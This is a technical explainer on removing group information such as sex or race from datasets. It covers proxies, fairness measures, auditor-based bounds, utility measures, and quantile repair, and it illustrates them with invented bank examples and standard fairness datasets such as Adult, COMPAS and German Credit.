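# Altering Features to Remove Group Information from Datasets, and the Cost in Data Utility

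## Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Banks, employers and courts train statistical models on records of past applicants and defendants to score new ones. Law or policy often forbids them to let sex, race or age affect the score. Deleting the protected column before training usually fails to prevent this, because other columns correlate with it and a model can find the same pattern there. Some methods therefore also change the values in the remaining columns until nobody can work out a person's group from them. Those changes also destroy information that a lender or an employer has good reason to want, so every such method involves a tradeoff between hiding the group and keeping the data useful.

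An invented bank has 200 past borrowers, 100 women and 100 men. It has deleted the sex column from its file, leaving occupation, weekly hours and whether each borrower repaid. The counts of women and men below come from the deleted column.

| Occupation | Weekly hours | Women | Men | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Under 35 | 40 | 10 | 40% |
| Clerical | 35 or more | 20 | 10 | 60% |
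| Repair trades | Under 35 | 20 | 10 | 60% |
| Repair trades | 35 or more | 20 | 70 | 80% |

Within each row, women and men repaid at the same rate. Guessing "woman" for every clerical worker and "man" for everyone else gets 140 of the 200 right, and guessing from hours alone does equally well. Using both columns and guessing "man" only for full-time repair workers gets 150 right. If the bank lends to everyone in rows where at least 60% repaid, it accepts 60 of the women and 90 of the men without looking at anyone's sex.

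### Proxies and fairness measures

The deleted column is the protected attribute, S, with S = 0 for the disadvantaged group (here women) and S = 1 for the advantaged one. X stands for the other features. Y is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and Y = 1 is the favourable value. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that partly reveals S. In the examples from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), the name on a résumé can reveal sex by itself, while a browsing history does so only through many entries together. In the loan example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the proxy is a postcode that happens to correlate with racial origin, and a bank's model learns that people from that postcode tend to default.

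Proxies are hard to deal with because many of them are also legitimate predictors. In the invented file, hours and occupation predict repayment equally well for both sexes.

Several measures describe how a decision rule treats the two groups. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision, such as granting the loan. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

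The disparate impact ratio divides the left side by the right, which gives 60/90, or 0.67, for the invented bank. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, count a ratio of 0.8 or less as disparate impact, a threshold they generalise from the "80% rule" of US employment regulators.

Equalized odds compares people whose outcomes were the same. It requires

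P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1,

so that true positive rates match across groups and false positive rates do too. The bank fails here as well. It accepts 71% of the women who repaid and 94% of the men who repaid, and among defaulters it accepts 45% of the women and 79% of the men.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict when base rates differ. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive, which in the invented file is 56% for women and 72% for men. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would satisfy equalized odds, but its disparate impact ratio would be 0.78. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of the field, count this as a drawback of demographic parity. They also criticize equalized odds for assuming that the recorded labels are sound. If past decisions or biased record-keeping shaped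 those labels, equal error rates measured against them are weak evidence of fairness.

### What happens on real data

Computer scientists call deleting the protected column and changing nothing else "fairness through unawareness". *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) tested it on Adult Income, a US census extract used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a gradient boosting model (a sum of many small trees) with and without the sex column. Accuracy and the disparate impact ratio barely changed. Removing men from the data until there were as many men as women did not help either.

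Their most instructive check is a test that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination. The tester changes the sex on a single record, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the decision changes. On the Adult dataset, the decision rarely changed, even for models whose decisions still differed sharply between men and women. This is expected, because changing the sex entry has little effect if the other columns already indicate the person's sex.

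Another way to detect the leak is to train a model to predict S from the remaining columns. Mervič (2023), in *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, trained a plain logistic regression on Adult and recovered sex with high accuracy. Raw accuracy somewhat overstates how well such a model performs, because two-thirds of the people in Adult are men; the balanced error rate corrects for this by averaging the error over the two groups. The model can recover sex partly because Adult has a "relationship" column whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, ran a test that searches each column for values concentrated in one group, and it flagged both.

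Deleting the proxies as well may be reasonable for "relationship". But Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, warn that removing every correlated feature could drastically reduce the data's usefulness, and the invented bank would have no features left. Removing one column can have only a modest effect. In Californian census data, Sharma found that very low schooling indicated membership of one small racial category. Dropping the schooling column lowered an income model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner) from 0.896 to 0.887. But a data owner who deletes dozens of weak proxies one by one has no clear point at which to stop.

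### The aim of repair

Repair keeps the columns but replaces the features X with altered features X̃ that depend less on S. It leaves S and Y as recorded. A repair level λ controls how much the features change, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair, which aims to make X̃ independent of S).

Independence is a strong property because it guarantees demographic parity for every later classifier that reads only X̃. Any such classifier accepts some set A of records, so its acceptance rate in group s is P(X̃ ∈ A | S = s). If X̃ is independent of S, this probability is the same for both groups whatever A is. Demographic parity therefore holds for any type of model and any task, including tasks the data owner did not anticipate. It holds even if the user is trying to discriminate, provided that X̃ is all the user has.

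The argument also covers imperfect repair. If X̃ still depends slightly on S, the gap between the two acceptance rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set A. Zhao and Gordon (2019) use a general form of this fact in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, namely that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

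In the invented file, the bank could alter 50 records so that the four rows, from top to bottom, contain 25, 15, 15 and 45 women and the same numbers of men. Twenty-five women would be recorded as full-time repair workers, and 25 men would no longer be. Every lending rule based on the rows would then accept equal numbers of women and men. If the altered borrowers repaid at the rate of the rows they came from, the repayment rates in the last column, which ranged from 40% to 80%, would become 52%, 63%, 63% and 71%, so the rows would still help predict who repays, but less well than before.

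The guarantee holds only if the columns are jointly independent of S, and cleaning them one at a time may not achieve that. Suppose half the women are part-time clerks and half are full-time repair workers, while half the men are full-time clerks and half are part-time repair workers. Occupation and hours are each independent of sex, but together they determine it. Even joint independence does not ensure equalized odds. If the bank lends to everyone outside the top row of the repaired file, it accepts 75% of each sex, but among those who repaid, it accepts 82% of the women and 78% of the men.

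Relabelling methods change Y, and reweighting methods change how much each record counts in training, but both leave X unchanged. Other methods constrain a model's training or adjust its decisions afterwards, so their users must repeat the work for each new model.

### Who alters the data and who uses them

That last difference matters most when one party holds the data and others build the models. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants its engineering, sales and marketing teams to use customer data. It could let each team train on the raw records and then audit every model, which takes more work as the number of models grows. Or it could set a fairness criterion and have one team, the data producer, alter the data before anyone else sees them. The other teams, the data users ("data consumers" in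 the paper), can then train whatever models they like without special care for fairness, and the company has to trust and check only the producer.

Releasing cleaned records once is not enough for this to work, because new applicants arrive with raw features. Zhao and Gordon write a prediction as h(g(X)), where the producer supplies g, the transformation of the features, and the user supplies h, the classifier on top. The parity argument covers only people whose features have gone through g. Suppose a user trains on the invented bank's repaired file and decides to lend only to groups in which more than 70% repaid, which means full-time repair workers. This rule accepts 45% of each sex among the repaired records. Among the original records, it accepts 20% of the women and 70% of the men, a ratio of 0.29, far worse than the 0.67 the bank started with.

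So the producer has to give the user g, or apply it to every new record before the user's model processes it. In the invented example, g moves women's and men's records in opposite directions, so the bank would have to know each new applicant's sex to hide it. Some methods avoid this requirement. Sharma's, for instance, uses S only in training, and afterwards computes the correction to a proxy from the person's other features.

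### The datasets that recur

Most experiments in this field use the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021, of which 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit. The American Community Survey (ACS) has since become common too. The sizes below come from Le Quy and colleagues, except those for the ACS, which come from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). The feature counts include the protected attributes.

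| Dataset | Records | Features | Label | Usual protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 (45,222 without missing values) | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Sex; also race and age |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex or age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 (6,172 after cleaning) | About 50 | Recidivism within two years | Race; also sex |
| ACS, income task | 1,664,500 | 10 | Income above $50,000 | Sex or race |

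Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey. According to its page in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) dataset repository, it covers people over 16 who worked and had some income. The features include education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours. UCI's codebook gives an overall base rate of 23.93%. Barach (2026) computed rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. Besse and colleagues put the ratio of the women's rate to the men's at 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.38, and the models they trained without any correction lowered it further.

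Adult is an unusual test because its $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but at the 89th among women. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and varied the threshold. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy noticeably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A small accuracy loss on Adult is therefore weak evidence that the loss will be small elsewhere.

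German Credit describes people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with features such as savings, credit history and the amount borrowed. Many papers use sex as the protected attribute, but they should not, because nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues explain that one code in the relevant column covers single men as well as women who are or have been married. Age is usable. Le Quy and colleagues report that 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under count as bad risks, compared with 27.2% of older borrowers. However, the younger group has only 190 people.

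The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica assembled the data from public records in Broward County, Florida, to check the tool for racial bias. The features cover demographics, criminal history and the current charge. Barach calculates a two-year recidivism rate of 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants, the two largest racial groups in the data. But the label records new arrests, which depend on which areas and people the police watch. Repair does not change the label Y, so a study that reports good predictions from repaired COMPAS data has shown only that the data can be used to predict re-arrest, which is not the same as reoffending.

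The ACS is a US Census Bureau survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. Ding and colleagues turned it into five prediction tasks, covering every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. One task is to predict income, as in Adult; the others are to predict employment, public health insurance coverage, a recent change of address and a long commute. Because the same population has several labels, a researcher can alter the features for one task and then test how useful they are for another.

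## Measuring group information and lost utility

Judging a repair requires measuring both how much the altered features X̃ still reveal about S and how much usefulness they have lost. Researchers have several measures for each, and the choice of measure can change which repair scores better.

### The best possible auditor

An auditor is a classifier that someone trains to predict S from X̃. For an auditor h, the balanced error rate (BER) is

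BER(h) = ½ [P(h(X̃) = 1 | S = 0) + P(h(X̃) = 0 | S = 1)].

An auditor that always names the larger group gets a BER of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

The lowest BER that any auditor can reach depends only on how far apart the two groups' distributions are. Let A be the set of records for which the auditor guesses S = 1, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the shares of the two groups that fall in A. The auditor is wrong about a share P₀(A) of group 0 and a share 1 − P₁(A) of group 1, so

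BER = ½ [1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A))].

The best auditor uses the set A for which P₁(A) − P₀(A) is largest. That largest difference is the total variation distance, TV, and therefore

min BER = ½ (1 − TV).

For each record, this best auditor guesses the group in which such a record is more likely (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022, *FARE*). In the invented bank's original file, full-time repair workers are the only type of record more common among men (70% of men and 20% of women), so TV is 0.5 and the lowest possible BER is 0.25.

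The same calculation shows why deleting one proxy can fail. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), group membership can be predicted from two features together with a BER of 0.20, and from either one alone with a BER of 0.225 or less. Deleting one feature therefore hid almost no group information, and the measured discrimination of a retrained logistic regression rose from 14.0% to 24.8%.

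### From error rate to disparate impact

A decision rule can also serve as a crude auditor if we treat each acceptance as a guess that S = 1. If the rule accepts a share a of the disadvantaged group and a share b of the advantaged group, its BER is ½ (1 + a − b). *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) uses this idea to prove the earlier limit on the parity gap, the difference between the two acceptance rates.

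Feldman and colleagues used it to connect BER with the 80% rule, and del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, restated the result for any threshold τ. The disparate impact ratio a/b is at most τ exactly when b is at least a/τ. Substituting this into the formula for BER shows that the ratio is at most τ exactly when

BER ≤ ½ − (a/2)(1/τ − 1).

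For a = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.4625. A decision rule that accepts 30% of the disadvantaged group therefore fails the 80% rule exactly when its BER is at most 0.4625, which means it accepts at least 37.5% of the advantaged group.

This gives the data producer a test that requires no access to anyone's model. If the best auditor has a BER above 0.4625, no rule that accepts 30% of the disadvantaged group can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues tried the test on Adult, German Credit and the results of a firefighters' promotion exam, at repair levels from 0 to 1. Models trained on datasets that passed almost never had a ratio below 0.8, and the few exceptions were very close to the threshold.

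The guarantee is weaker for selective decisions. The bound in del Barrio and colleagues implies that the ratio is at least a/(a + TV), where a is the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate. If TV is 0.075, the guaranteed minimum is 0.8 for a rule that accepts 30% of the disadvantaged group, but only 0.21 for a rule that accepts 2%. A small amount of remaining group information could therefore matter a great deal for a scholarship even if it hardly matters for ordinary loans.

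### Dependence that ordinary correlation misses

Ordinary correlation measures only how closely two columns follow a straight line. Suppose half the women in a file work 20 hours a week and half work 60, while every man works 40. The correlation between sex and hours is zero because the averages are equal, yet anyone who knows a person's hours can tell their sex. Checking columns one at a time also misses combinations, such as the earlier case in which occupation and hours revealed sex only together.

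Mutual information detects both kinds of dependence. It is the average number of bits that the record reveals about the group:

I(X̃; S) = Σ p(x, s) log₂ [p(x, s) / (p(x) p(s))].

The mutual information between X̃ and S is zero only if they are independent, and with two groups of equal size it cannot exceed 1 bit. It is 1 bit in the example with 20, 40 and 60 hours, and 0.20 bits in the invented bank's original file. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) rely on a proof by Gupta and co-authors that low mutual information limits the parity gap of every later model. They also explain that computing mutual information exactly is intractable for the learned representations they study, so researchers use upper bounds. A follow-up paper, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*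 (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found such bounds too loose to give practical guarantees without losing utility.

The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation keeps the familiar scale from 0 to 1. It is the highest ordinary correlation that anyone could obtain by first transforming X̃ and S in any way they like:

ρ(X̃, S) = sup E[f(X̃) g(S)],

where f(X̃) and g(S) must have mean 0 and variance 1. Replacing hours with the distance from 40 hours, for instance, turns the zero correlation above into a perfect one. In the bank's file, occupation and hours each have a correlation of 0.41 with sex, but ρ for the two together is 0.51.

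Like mutual information, ρ is zero only when the variables are independent. Further processing of the data cannot raise ρ, and the same is true of total variation. But Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that keeping ρ low for every possible model can reduce utility more than necessary when the data will be used for a single known task.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that if any function is allowed, a complicated enough one will find a link between X̃ and S in a finite sample even when the two are independent. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which considers only smooth functions. The functions covered therefore limit the accuracy of any dependence estimate, just as the auditor limits the accuracy of a measured BER.

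### Why a failed auditor is weak evidence

If an auditor predicts S better than chance, the data still contain group information. A BER of 0.3, for example, means that TV is at least 0.4. But a BER of 0.5 means only that this auditor failed, and a stronger model, more training data or another combination of features might still recover S.

In Feldman and colleagues' experiments on Adult, for example, a naive Bayes auditor (a simple model that treats the features as independent within each group) reached a BER of 0.5, yet further repair kept improving the disparate impact ratio of the income predictions. They explain this by saying that BER cannot rise above 0.5. But if 0.5 had been the lowest BER any auditor could achieve, TV would have been zero and the ratio would already have been 1, apart from sampling error. The auditor probably failed to detect some remaining group information.

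Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to turn tweets into lists of numbers useful for predicting sentiment. At the same time, they trained an auditor to predict the author's race from those numbers, and trained the network to make the auditor fail, a method called adversarial training. The groups were of equal size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the auditor's accuracy ended at 49.0%. They then trained a new auditor of the same design on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy rose to 59.7%. The training had removed some information, since an auditor reached 64.5% without it, but the network had mainly learned to defeat the particular auditor it was trained against.

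Later work has found the same problem. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a plain logistic regression recovered much of the information that adversarial training had appeared to reduce. Akbari and colleagues tested methods for removing gender or race from the numerical representations inside language models. They ran several nonlinear auditors on each result and reported the accuracy of the best one. On three datasets with representations tuned to the task, that auditor still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method was applied.

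In tests by its developers, Obliviator brought prediction of the group attribute close to chance. But Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) caution in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that existing nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether an attribute has been removed or has only become harder to recover. Their own method provably removes the attribute completely, but only under ideal conditions that training on a finite sample may not reach.

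The result also depends on whether the auditor is given the label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate auditors for each value of the label, such as each profession in a set of biographies. Representations that revealed little to a single linear auditor often revealed much more to auditors trained on one profession. This matters for equalized odds, which compares people with the same label. The label can also reveal group membership. Guessing "man" for everyone who repaid the invented bank gives a BER of 0.42, no matter how well the bank repairs the other columns.

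### Bounds that cover every auditor

A data producer can limit the accuracy of all auditors by making the altered data simple enough to work out the best one. Jovanović and colleagues use a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same altered record. The data producer counts the people from each group in each cell, uses these counts to estimate the best auditor's accuracy, and calculates an upper limit with confidence intervals. With a chosen probability, that limit holds for every classifier trained on the altered records, without assumptions about the original data.

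The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the invented bank checks its repair on 100 new women and 100 new men and finds that each of the four rows is as common among the women as among the men. A simple bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every possible set of rows) still allows a true TV of up to 0.36 at 95% confidence. With 100,000 people of each sex, the bound falls to 0.011.

Luo, Wang and colleagues developed FRG, a method that lets the data producer choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level. FRG generates a candidate transformation, trains an auditor against it and tests the result on held-out data. If the test fails, it returns no transformation. Across 20 training sets for each of three datasets, including Adult and ACS income, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. Several earlier methods met the limit on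 validation data but often exceeded it on test data, especially when the task was to predict S.

Jovanović and colleagues' method also stayed within the limits in these experiments, but the gap it could guarantee was often several times larger than the one requested. FRG's guarantee is tighter, but it assumes the best possible auditor, and in practice the auditor is another trained model. The looser guarantee is therefore safer for a data producer who must plan for unknown and possibly hostile users.

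### Closeness to the original data

The simplest measure of lost utility is average distortion, the average size of the change to a record, such as E‖X − X̃‖². It requires no label, so the data producer can calculate it before anyone chooses a task. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, justify keeping it small by noting that small changes to the features cause only a small loss of accuracy in models built on weighted sums of the features. However, a model with large weights magnifies small changes. The producer also has to decide how to compare changes in features with different units, such as how many years of schooling count as much as an hour of work.

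Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the least average movement that would turn one into the other. With squared distances and a single numerical feature, the formula is

W₂²(F, G) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|² du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the first distribution lies. The calculation matches the lowest value in one distribution with the lowest in the other, and so on upwards. As a measure of utility it has a blind spot, because it ignores which person has which value. Shuffling a column at random among all the borrowers leaves its distribution unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the column can no longer predict anything.

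Researchers also use the Wasserstein distance between the two groups to guide repair. del Barrio and colleagues note that total variation is the natural distance for fairness but is hard to compute. The two distances can differ greatly. If every woman worked 40.0 hours and every man 40.1, the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.1 hours, but the total variation would be 1, and an auditor could always tell a person's group from their hours.

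Mutual information between X̃ and X measures how much of the original record someone could still work out from the altered one. For Simai and colleagues, the ideal altered version is the one with the most information about X among all those independent of S. Average distortion is an imperfect substitute, because a small numerical change can erase an important distinction. Mutual information, however, stays the same if the producer replaces every value with an arbitrary code, even though a simple model might then be unable to use the column. It also counts irrelevant details as much as useful ones.

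Another approach is to preserve rank, so that everyone keeps the same percentile within their own group. Feldman and colleagues wanted this so that an employer could still choose stronger applicants over weaker ones. However, the distances between applicants can still change, and so can the order of two applicants from different groups. It is also unclear whether preserving rank helps prediction. In their experiments, a partial repair that could reverse some ranks had about the same utility as one that preserved them all.

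### Performance on a task

The most direct measure of utility is how well a model predicts Y from the altered features. Accuracy is easy to understand but can mislead when one label is much more common. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time. Feldman and colleagues define utility as 1 minus the model's balanced error rate (BER) for Y, so the same prediction scores only 50%. Full repair reduced this utility from about 74% to 72% on Adult with sex as the protected attribute. On German Credit with age, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

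AUC measures how well a model ranks people, without fixing a cut-off. For the invented bank, the most accurate prediction from the four rows is right for 69% of borrowers before repair and 64% after. Because 64% of all borrowers repaid, the repaired columns do not improve accuracy over predicting repayment for everyone. But AUC falls only from 0.69 to 0.59, which is still better than the 0.5 of a random ranking, so the bank could use the repaired columns to decide whom to consider first.

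These scores apply only to the tasks that someone has tested, and they treat the recorded labels as correct.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a lender has one feature, a credit score. Of 200 women, half score 40 and half score 50. Of 200 men, half score 60 and half score 70. Within each sex, all the higher scorers repaid and all the lower scorers defaulted. Two different repairs would each hide sex completely. The first gives all 400 people a score of 55, and the second adds 20 points to each woman's score and leaves the men's alone.

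| Repair | Average squared change | Mutual information with the original score | Best accuracy for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 55 | 125 | 0 bits | 50% |
| Women gain 20 points | 200 | 1 bit | 100% |

The first repair has the lower average distortion, but it makes the score useless. The second changes the data more but keeps the distinction that predicts repayment. The original score contained 2 bits of information, one of which revealed sex, so the second repair keeps as much as any full repair could.

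Utility scores are comparable only between repairs that hide the group equally well. Akbari and colleagues therefore plot task accuracy against the auditor's accuracy throughout the removal process. Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on predicting profession from biographies while hiding gender. When the auditor's accuracy on gender was about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy was about 74% with their method. It was about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator could use the profession labels during removal. They attribute the difference to preserving mutual information with the original data, whereas Obliviator uses HSIC, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

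Even when methods are matched by how much group information an auditor can recover, the comparison depends on the choice of auditor. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* matched methods using a linear auditor. On several datasets, a competing method left less group information that a nonlinear auditor could recover, but it often did worse on the task. Ranking the methods with the linear auditor alone would count the competing method's lower task score against it but ignore the extra information it removed.

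## Quantile repair of single features

The lender in the last example has a better option than either repair in the table. It could add 10 points to each woman's score and subtract 10 from each man's. Half of each sex would then score 50 and half would score 60, so the score would hide sex completely but still separate those who repaid from those who defaulted. The average squared change would be 100, less than for either repair in the table.

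The method of Feldman and colleagues, which software packages call the disparate impact remover, produces this repair. It finds each person's rank within their own group, then gives them the value at the same rank in a distribution common to all groups. The protected attribute need not define the groups used for ranking. Feldman and colleagues mention a Texas law that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. Students compete on their rank within their school, and the school they attend correlates with race.

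### The rule for one feature

Let Fₛ(x) be the share of group s with a value of x or less, and let Fₛ⁻¹(u) be the value at rank u in that group, so that Fₛ⁻¹(0.5) is the group's median. At each rank u, the common distribution takes the median of the groups' values:

G⁻¹(u) = median over s of Fₛ⁻¹(u).

With two groups, this is the point halfway between the two values. Each person in group s then receives

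X̃ = G⁻¹(Fₛ(X)).

To see why X̃ hides S, suppose that X is continuous, so that no two people tie. A tenth of the women are in the women's bottom tenth and a tenth of the men are in the men's, and likewise for every other rank. Fₛ(X) is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, and applying the same function G⁻¹ to it gives every group the same distribution:

P(X̃ ≤ t | S = s) = P(Fₛ(X) ≤ G(t) | S = s) = G(t).

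The right-hand side does not depend on s.

This argument works for any common distribution, including one that gives everybody a score of 55. Feldman and colleagues choose the median because it requires the least movement. For a single numerical feature, the Wasserstein distance with unsquared distances is the area between two quantile curves, so they can minimise the total distance to all the groups separately at each rank. The median of the groups' values at that rank has the smallest total distance to them. With two groups, any value between the two gives the same total, and the midpoint makes both groups move equally far. It also minimises the sum of squared distances, which makes the common distribution a Wasserstein barycentre.

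The repair preserves the ranking within each group. Each group's quantile curve rises with u, so the median of the curves does too. A woman who scored higher than another woman before the repair therefore cannot score lower than her after it.

### A worked example with test scores

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the method with invented SAT scores that are normally distributed within each gender. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman z standard deviations above the women's mean scores 550 + 100z, and a man in the same position among men scores 400 + 50z. Repair moves both scores to their midpoint, 475 + 75z, so both groups end up with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

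A man who scored 500 is two standard deviations above the men's mean, so his score becomes 625. A woman needs an original score of 750 to reach the same value. A woman who scored 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's mean, and her score becomes 437.5. (Feldman and colleagues call two standard deviations the 95th percentile, but it is about the 97.7th.)

Two people who had the same score are now 187.5 points apart. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the groups differed. If the test underrates men but ranks them correctly against each other, the repair corrects a fault in the test. But if a score of 500 predicts the same grades for a man as for a woman, the repair throws away accurate information and puts the man ahead of an equally well-prepared woman. The calculation is the same in both cases because it uses only X and S. Whether an employer or a university can legally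 adjust scores by group is a separate question.

### Two kinds of partial repair

Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value:

X̃ = (1 − λ)X + λG⁻¹(Fₛ(X)).

At λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's becomes 468.75. The women's scores have a mean of 512.5 and a standard deviation of 87.5, and the men's have a mean of 437.5 and a standard deviation of 62.5. The lowest BER any auditor could reach rises from 0.15 in the original scores to 0.30, compared with 0.5 after full repair.

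Geometric repair preserves rank within each group at every λ, because both terms in the formula rise with X. It also moves each group's distribution exactly a fraction λ of the way to the common one, but it does not necessarily hide the same fraction of the group information. Del Barrio and colleagues show that if the groups start far enough apart, an auditor can still separate them perfectly at a λ close to 1.

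Combinatorial repair sorts the groups' values at each rank from lowest to highest, then moves each person part of the way from their own group's position in that order towards the middle position. Every repaired value already occurs in the data, which is useful for a column such as number of children, where geometric repair could produce 1.5.

However, combinatorial repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Suppose there are five groups and their values at some rank are 10, 20, 50, 90 and 100. Half repair moves the person with 100 from fifth place to fourth, which gives them 90. At a slightly higher rank the values are 10, 20, 50, 101 and 200, where 101 belongs to someone in the same group as the person with 100. Half repair moves this second person half a place down from fourth, which the method rounds to third, so they receive 50 and fall behind the first person, whom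 they had outscored. Feldman and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that raising λ always makes S harder to predict under this method.

### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues tried both kinds of partial repair on the three datasets from their BER test: Adult (repaired for sex), German Credit (for age) and Ricci, the small dataset of firefighters' exam results (for race). They first removed any other protected attributes and every unordered categorical column, then scaled the remaining columns from 0 to 1. On Adult and German Credit, they measured utility with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two labels using a weighted sum of the features.

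The Ricci dataset contains the results of 118 firefighters who took the promotion exams that led to the US Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano. It records their race, which of two exams they took, and their oral, written and combined scores. A combined score of 70% made a candidate eligible for promotion. Feldman and colleagues grouped Black and Hispanic candidates together, repaired the scores and applied the same 70% rule to them. They used the rule's decisions on the original scores as labels, so utility starts at 100% and every change in who passes counts as an error, even though nobody knows who would have made the better officer. The test set, a third of the data, has only about 39 people.

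Before repair, the disparate impact ratio was below 0.8 on all three datasets, and repair could raise it above 0.8 on each. Full repair reduced utility slightly on Adult (from about 74% to 72%) but greatly on German Credit (from about 72% to 50%). Geometric and combinatorial repair gave similar results. At some repair levels the ratio exceeded 1, meaning the classifier favoured the previously disadvantaged group, which Feldman and colleagues consider unfair to the other group.

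Adult's "relationship" column is an unordered category, so Feldman and colleagues deleted it, along with occupation and marital status, before taking the first measurement. The small two-point drop on Adult therefore excludes any utility lost in those deletions.

The collapse on German Credit is harder to explain. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the labels are the reason, since other fairness methods also lose accuracy on this dataset. But full repair keeps borrowers in order within each age group, so a numerical column that separates good from bad risks among older borrowers, who make up 81% of the total, should still do so after repair. The small sample (the test set has only about 60 younger borrowers), columns with few distinct values, or the choice of classifier may have contributed.

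In another experiment on Adult, they repaired for race and sex at once by treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race alone and for sex alone, rather than their sum. They think the size of the dataset helped, because every subgroup remained large. However, they measured fairness by averaging the ratios of the three other groups to white men, and this average can be above 0.8 even if one group's ratio is still well below it.

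Feldman and colleagues also compared their results on Adult and German Credit with published results for three other fairness methods. At any given level of fairness, they could find a repair level and a classifier that together were more accurate than the other methods. Repair explains only part of this advantage. Even on unrepaired data, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the one in the published comparison, possibly because they gave the two labels equal weight.

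### Why repairing each column can fail

The proof above covers one feature. For data with several features, Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately, which can leave S perfectly predictable.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are test scores, scaled so that each follows the same normal distribution with mean 0 in both groups. Among women the two scores are always equal, and among men they are always opposite, so a man with 1.2 on the first has −1.2 on the second. For each column, F₀ and F₁ are the same, so the common distribution G equals them both, G⁻¹(Fₛ(x)) = x, and even full repair changes nothing. Yet anyone who sees both columns can tell a person's sex by checking whether the scores have the same sign. The total variation distance between the groups' joint distributions is 1, and the lowest possible BER is 0.

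*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses the same construction to test a measure of dependence. A third variable records whether two independent normal variables have the same sign. The measure is close to zero between the third variable and either normal variable alone, but clearly above zero between the third variable and both normal variables together.

Milder versions of the problem are more realistic. If the two scores are jointly normal in each group, with a correlation of 0.5 among women and −0.5 among men, the best auditor guesses "woman" when the scores have the same sign and is right two-thirds of the time. Each score has the same distribution in both groups, so repair still changes nothing, and neither a plain logistic regression nor a naive Bayes auditor would find the leak.

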